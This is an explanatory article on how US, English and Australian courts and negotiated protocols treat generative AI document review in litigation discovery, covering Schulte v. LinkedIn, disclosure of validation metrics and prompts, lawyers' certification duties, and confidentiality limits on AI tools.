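In 2012, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck of New York wrote the first judicial opinion approving technology-assisted review (TAR), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Many lawyers had doubted that a court would accept it. Peck told them they no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig" (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*). He approved TAR for appropriate cases with many documents, provided the lawyers used a reasonable process with quality control.

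Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck called it "black letter law", meaning settled law, that courts will let a producing party use TAR if it wants to. He also wrote that courts were split on how much the party must reveal about its process when the two sides have not agreed on disclosure, and courts are still split on this.

### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

On June 30, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in California signed the first federal ruling on a generative AI tool that made the final decisions about which documents were responsive. In the case, LinkedIn Premium subscribers accuse LinkedIn of monopolising its market and overcharging them. An earlier order in the case set the rules for electronically stored information (an "ESI protocol") and required a party to disclose whether it intended to use technology-assisted review (TAR) to filter out non-responsive documents.

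On May 15, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and told them it would run Relativity's aiR for Review on the documents those strings returned. The plaintiffs asked for more information eight days later. LinkedIn replied that it had used no training set, that the tool would make the final responsiveness decisions, and that people would check samples from each label category. The tool would review 204,444 documents.

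The plaintiffs asked Beeler to:

- stop LinkedIn from applying search strings before the AI review;
- make it run the tool on all the files of the 19 custodians;
- make it disclose figures about the review, including elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the AI's labels.

She refused all three. On the search strings, the plaintiffs argued that filtering "artificially reduce[s]" the set of documents the tool reviews, which is true of any filter. They did not argue that these 25 strings were too narrow, and had not objected when LinkedIn disclosed them. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) lists the two decisions Beeler relied on, from 2013 and 2020, which both allowed search terms before older forms of TAR. She ordered the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and let the plaintiffs return to court if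 the sides could not agree on specific changes. Published commentary had reported no further order on the strings by early August.

Running the tool on everything would have been a heavy burden, since the files of two custodians came to about 800 gigabytes and those of all 19 would have come to several terabytes. According to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), Beeler counted the cost of processing, hosting and human review. AI mainly reduces the cost of human review, so a cheaper tool would not necessarily have changed her decision. She did not rule that falling AI prices can never justify a larger review.

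Beeler gave two reasons for refusing the plaintiffs' request for the figures. First, the protocol required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using TAR. She treated aiR as a form of TAR and found that LinkedIn had told the plaintiffs more than it had to. Second, the plaintiffs were seeking "discovery on discovery", an investigation of how an opponent searched for documents rather than of the facts of the dispute. Following a 2024 decision, *Taylor v. Google*, she required them to show a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. They had pointed only to the size of the review population, which she held was not enough.

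### What *Schulte* did not decide

The order does not bind any other court. It also doesn't decide whether AI may make the final call on responsiveness, because the plaintiffs never challenged that. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), a retired judge who is now a lawyer at DLA Piper, calls the order the first federal decision accepting the practice but acknowledges that nobody contested the point. The order accepted the practice only in the sense that Beeler let the review go ahead. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* more cautiously describes the order as resolving one dispute on one record.

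Toal and colleagues write that the process around the tool, including sampling and validation, made LinkedIn's review defensible. But Beeler had only LinkedIn's description of the checks, not their results, so the order doesn't show how accurate the review was.

Treating generative AI as TAR helped LinkedIn because its protocol required so little, but it could hurt a party whose protocol requires detailed disclosures about TAR. Arnold & Porter points out that those requirements would probably apply to generative AI too. A party that signed such a protocol years ago might have to give its opponent information about a language model, which it never expected to do.

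### Two negotiated protocols

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, agreed to more disclosure in its case against Tesla, and Judge Jacqueline Corley approved the agreement in February 2025. *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), an article by TransPerfect Legal, which sells review services, calls this one of the earliest public examples of a court recognising generative AI review, if not the first.

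Tesla had told the EEOC that it might use TAR or generative AI after narrowing the documents with search terms. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Second Stipulated Order Re* (2025), if either side wants to use such a tool as a substitute for lawyers' responsiveness review, the two must try in good faith to agree on the technology, the process and a statistically sound way to measure recall. The producing party must disclose enough about its tools to make that discussion meaningful. The agreement doesn't set a recall target or a sample size.

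Tesla's protocol also requires a party that expects to combine search terms with TAR to say so before the two sides negotiate the search terms. The opponent can then ask for broader terms, knowing that software will sort the results. A party also can't withhold a document that it knows, or reasonably should know, is responsive just because the search missed it. Suppose the refrigeration maker's AI had missed the chief engineer's email, but a lawyer came across it while preparing a witness. Under such a clause, the maker would have to produce the email unless it was privileged.

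A much stricter agreement followed in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a copyright class action in which authors accuse an AI company of training its language models on pirated books. Magistrate Judge Robert Illman approved the agreement in early July 2026, about a week after *Schulte* and in the same federal district. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists its main terms, and *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, by the discovery lawyer Twigger, explains them in more detail.

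| | *Schulte* | *EEOC v. Tesla* | *James v. Cerebras* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the terms arose | Agreed protocol, then a contested ruling | Agreement | Agreement |
| Use of AI | Disclosed as TAR | Disclosed and discussed | Disclosed, with the model, its version and where it runs |
| Prompts | Not disclosed | No specific rule | Disclosed, with changes marked within three business days |
| Test of unflagged documents | Results not disclosed | Method to be negotiated | Random sample at 95% confidence, with a margin of two percentage points |
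| Recall and precision | Not disclosed | Method for measuring recall to be negotiated | Reported |
| Elusion | Not disclosed | No limit | Above 3%, the parties discuss it and the producing party takes corrective steps |

That margin usually means reading about 2,401 unflagged documents. Twigger calls it tight, and the 3% limit fairly aggressive.

How strict that limit is depends on the collection. If only 2% of the documents are responsive, an AI that marked every document "not responsive" would easily meet the limit, even though its recall would be zero. The parties must also report recall, which would reveal the failure, but Twigger describes a duty to take corrective steps only when elusion is too high.

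The protocol also covers layering, or using two methods in sequence, as LinkedIn did. A party must disclose the plan in advance, compare the number of documents with and without the extra filter, and let the other side sample what the filter removed. The *Schulte* plaintiffs had asked LinkedIn to run the full collection, several terabytes, through the tool. Sampling the documents that LinkedIn's search strings excluded would have cost it far less and could have shown whether the strings were too narrow.

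Other terms address problems specific to generative AI. People must confirm every privilege decision and check for invented content, misleading summaries and wrong labels. The producing party must say which file types it reviewed without the AI, and how. It must also state that the e-discovery industry generally accepts the system as reasonably reliable. Twigger asks who decides this for a tool that may be six months old. The vendor may also update the model during the review, and she thinks the parties would probably have to document every change.

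The federal rules did not require the parties to agree to all this. Twigger guesses that they wanted to avoid a series of expensive disputes, since some of the defence lawyers also represent OpenAI in similar copyright cases. She says she would not have agreed to it herself and that only a party with money and experienced vendors could comply. For a dispute over a few thousand documents, the sample alone might cost more than the AI saves.

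Comparing *Schulte* and *Cerebras* shows that parties can agree to disclosures that a judge may refuse to order later. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) presents the cases as opposite answers to whether generative AI is a form of TAR or needs its own rules. That overstates the conflict, because Illman approved an agreement and did not have to decide the question.

### Who gets to see the validation results?

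Judges have practical reasons to limit discovery on discovery. An argument over how a party searched its files can cost a lot without revealing anything about the conduct at issue in the lawsuit. Toal and colleagues add that the producing party usually knows best how to search its own data, so a judge should step in only if there is concrete evidence that the process failed.

Only the producing party has the documents needed to measure elusion. ComplexDiscovery calls this an asymmetry, because the other side has to identify a gap in the production before it can see the figures that might reveal one.

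The receiving party can find some gaps on its own. Suppose the supermarket's files contain 200 emails that it sent to the refrigeration maker about failed compressors, and the maker's production includes only 110 of them. The supermarket can show a judge which 90 are missing, unless the two sides had agreed that the maker could leave such emails out. This works best for messages that the supermarket already has or can see mentioned elsewhere. It is much less likely to reveal that the maker's internal emails are missing, and those may matter most.

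A party that has already tested its review would need little extra work to disclose the main results. The maker could report its sample size, what it found and the estimated recall in a few lines. The bigger burden is the argument that may follow. The supermarket might question who labelled the sample, demand to see the sampled documents marked not responsive, and then dispute those labels too.

Requiring error rates only from parties that use AI would be hard to justify. Parties rarely have to disclose how many documents their contract lawyers missed, although the team in the opioid study missed about a third of the documents the expert considered responsive. A better rule would have every party in a large case report the same few numbers, however it reviewed its documents. The *Broiler Chicken* order of 2018 came close to this by requiring validation for both human review and TAR.

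Two days after Beeler signed her order, another court in the same district decided a related dispute differently. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber* ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of TAR training documents that its reviewers had marked not responsive. The FTC had objected to the scope of Uber's production, and the sample would give the agency some insight into how Uber had trained the software.

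It is unclear how that ruling would apply to generative AI, which needs no training set. The nearest equivalent is the set of documents lawyers used to test the prompt. Berman and colleagues expect courts to keep reaching different results, especially where the parties have no protocol.

Courts also haven't settled whether an opponent can see the prompts. Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to treat prompts as work product, like the written instructions that firms give human reviewers. A writer at eDiscovery Today was surprised that the *Cerebras* parties agreed to disclose theirs. Under that agreement, a party can withhold a proprietary prompt but must list it and let the opposing lawyers inspect it. Courts have protected some litigants' prompts, but Twigger notes that those litigants were using AI to prepare their cases, not to choose which documents to produce.

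The content of the prompt should matter, because a prompt that names the witnesses the lawyers are worried about reveals far more of their strategy than one that only restates the document request. Lawyers who leave such details out will reveal less if a judge orders them to disclose the prompt. Berman and colleagues also leave open whether an opponent could obtain the tool's written reasons for each label, which no lawyer drafted.

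### Signing for documents nobody has read

Under Federal Rule 26(g), a lawyer must sign each response to a document request. By signing, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the response is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable or unduly burdensome. If a certification violates the rule without substantial justification, the court must sanction the lawyer, the client or both.

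The rule has never required the signing lawyer to read every document. ComplexDiscovery argues that when people don't read most of the documents, the reasonable inquiry consists of writing the prompt, sampling the results and keeping records of both. The maker's lawyer should therefore be able to explain what the filters removed, how the team defined "responsive", which files the AI couldn't read, what the team found in the samples and what it did about any failures.

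An agreement can add to a lawyer's obligations and risks. Twigger quotes a term in the *Cerebras* protocol under which lawyers remain responsible for the "accuracy and completeness" of every production. Read literally, this term requires more than a reasonable inquiry can guarantee. The protocol is also a court order, so a party that skips an agreed check risks sanctions even if its production turns out to be good.

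Lawyers also answer to professional regulators. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how existing ethics rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own version of the rules. Three of the duties it covers are especially relevant to document review.

The duty of competence requires lawyers to reasonably understand what the tool can and can't do. They needn't be experts in the technology, but they must check its output before relying on it, and how much checking is suitable depends on the tool and the task. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts, and who may not have to read them all after testing the tool on a smaller set by comparing the summaries with the contracts and finding them accurate. This example also supports sampling in document review, as long as the lawyer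 tests the tool on documents from the same collection.

The duty of supervision covers the people who use the tool and the outside companies that run it. Firms need clear policies and training, and a senior lawyer has to make sure people follow them. In *McDermott*, nobody could show that anyone had read the sample. A supervisor could have caught this by asking for the completed labels and the reader's name.

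Finally, the duty of confidentiality applies before the first document reaches the tool. The opinion says that lawyers need the client's informed consent before putting information about a case into a self-learning tool, which could later reveal it to other users. General wording in the contract between lawyer and client is not enough. A review platform that doesn't train on the documents avoids that risk, but the lawyer needs to find out whether the platform trains on them, because its labels don't show this.

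### Which tools may hold confidential documents?

Lawsuits often involve trade secrets or personal information, so courts issue protective orders that limit what the recipient may do with confidential documents. Some of these orders now cover AI. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) describes two such decisions, *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* and *Morgan v. V2X*. Neither bans AI from litigation altogether.

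In *Morgan*, an employment discrimination case in Colorado, the plaintiff represented himself and seemed to have put the company's confidential information into an AI tool. Both sides wanted the protective order to mention AI but disagreed about the wording. He proposed allowing any "secure, closed-circuit" system that did not train on the data. The company proposed stricter terms that seemed to match its own contracts with AI providers.

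Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, wrote her own version. A party may put confidential information into an AI tool only if a contract:

- prohibits the provider from storing or using it to train or improve its model;
- prohibits the provider from passing it to anyone else, unless this is essential to the service and the recipient accepts equally strong obligations;
- lets the party have it deleted on request.

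The party must also keep written proof of these terms. The federal magistrate judge held that federal work product protection can cover the AI material of someone without a lawyer. But she ordered the plaintiff to name any tool in which he had used the company's confidential information, because he had not shown how naming it would reveal his strategy.

She recognised that the clause would rule out most, if not all, of the free and cheap mainstream AI tools, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Companies can buy business accounts with stronger terms, but an individual may be unable to get or afford them. She therefore warned both sides not to label too much information confidential. Twigger sees a new temptation to over-label, because the label now also limits which software an opponent can use to analyse the documents.

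These clauses matter most to the side that receives a production. If the supermarket wants to search the maker's confidential documents with AI, it has to check the AI provider's contract first. The protective order in *Cerebras* states that the parties' business accounts with ChatGPT and Harvey, a legal AI tool, meet its requirements. Twigger stresses that the order approves the contracts behind those accounts, not the products in general. A consumer version of the same chatbot could fail to meet the requirements.

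The producing side also needs to check its vendor. ComplexDiscovery reports that, according to Relativity's documentation, the Microsoft service behind aiR does not retain document data and nobody uses the documents to train models. ComplexDiscovery advises comparing those statements with the contract, which is also the kind of proof the *Morgan* order requires.

### England and Australia

An English court accepted predictive coding in 2016 in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*. The judge defined it broadly as review by computer software instead of people. That definition seems to include generative AI, but the working group on disclosure reform wants the rules to make this clear.

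Under Practice Direction 57AD, parties in England's main commercial courts should discuss technology before they start searching. If they decide against TAR, they should explain why, particularly when there are more than 50,000 documents to review. TransPerfect Legal describes this as making TAR the default in large cases, which is a little stronger than a duty to explain. Even so, an English party would normally have to discuss its search method with the other side in a set form, whereas the protocol in *Schulte* required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using TAR.

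Under the direction, the party itself signs the certificate that it has complied with its disclosure duties, while in the United States its lawyer signs the response. But English lawyers must carry out a review to satisfy themselves that each privilege claim is properly made. That duty would be hard to reconcile with letting software withhold documents as privileged without a lawyer checking them.

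English judges have not gone as far as Beeler did. In December 2025, the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist UK court with its own procedural rules, considered AI review in *Gormsen v. Meta Platforms*. According to ComplexDiscovery, the tribunal refused either to require or to forbid AI, and said it was neither experimental nor generally inappropriate when it assists human review under rigorous checks. The tribunal also doubted that language models could handle a case that complex. Whittaker's *AI-Assisted Disclosure* suggests that the reasoning in *Schulte* may appeal to lawyers in England and Wales, but *Gormsen* supports using AI to assist human reviewers, not to make the final decisions.

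Australian courts accepted predictive coding at about the same time as English courts did. In *McConnell Dowell Constructors v. Santam*, a court in Victoria approved it for a complex construction dispute, mainly to control costs. In New South Wales, the Supreme Court's practice note on generative AI has since February 2025 barred people from giving an AI tool documents that an opponent was compelled to produce, unless they are satisfied that the material will stay confidential within a controlled system, be used only for that case and not train a model. These conditions resemble the ones in *Morgan*, but they apply without either side having to ask, whereas American judges have so far written such clauses case by case.
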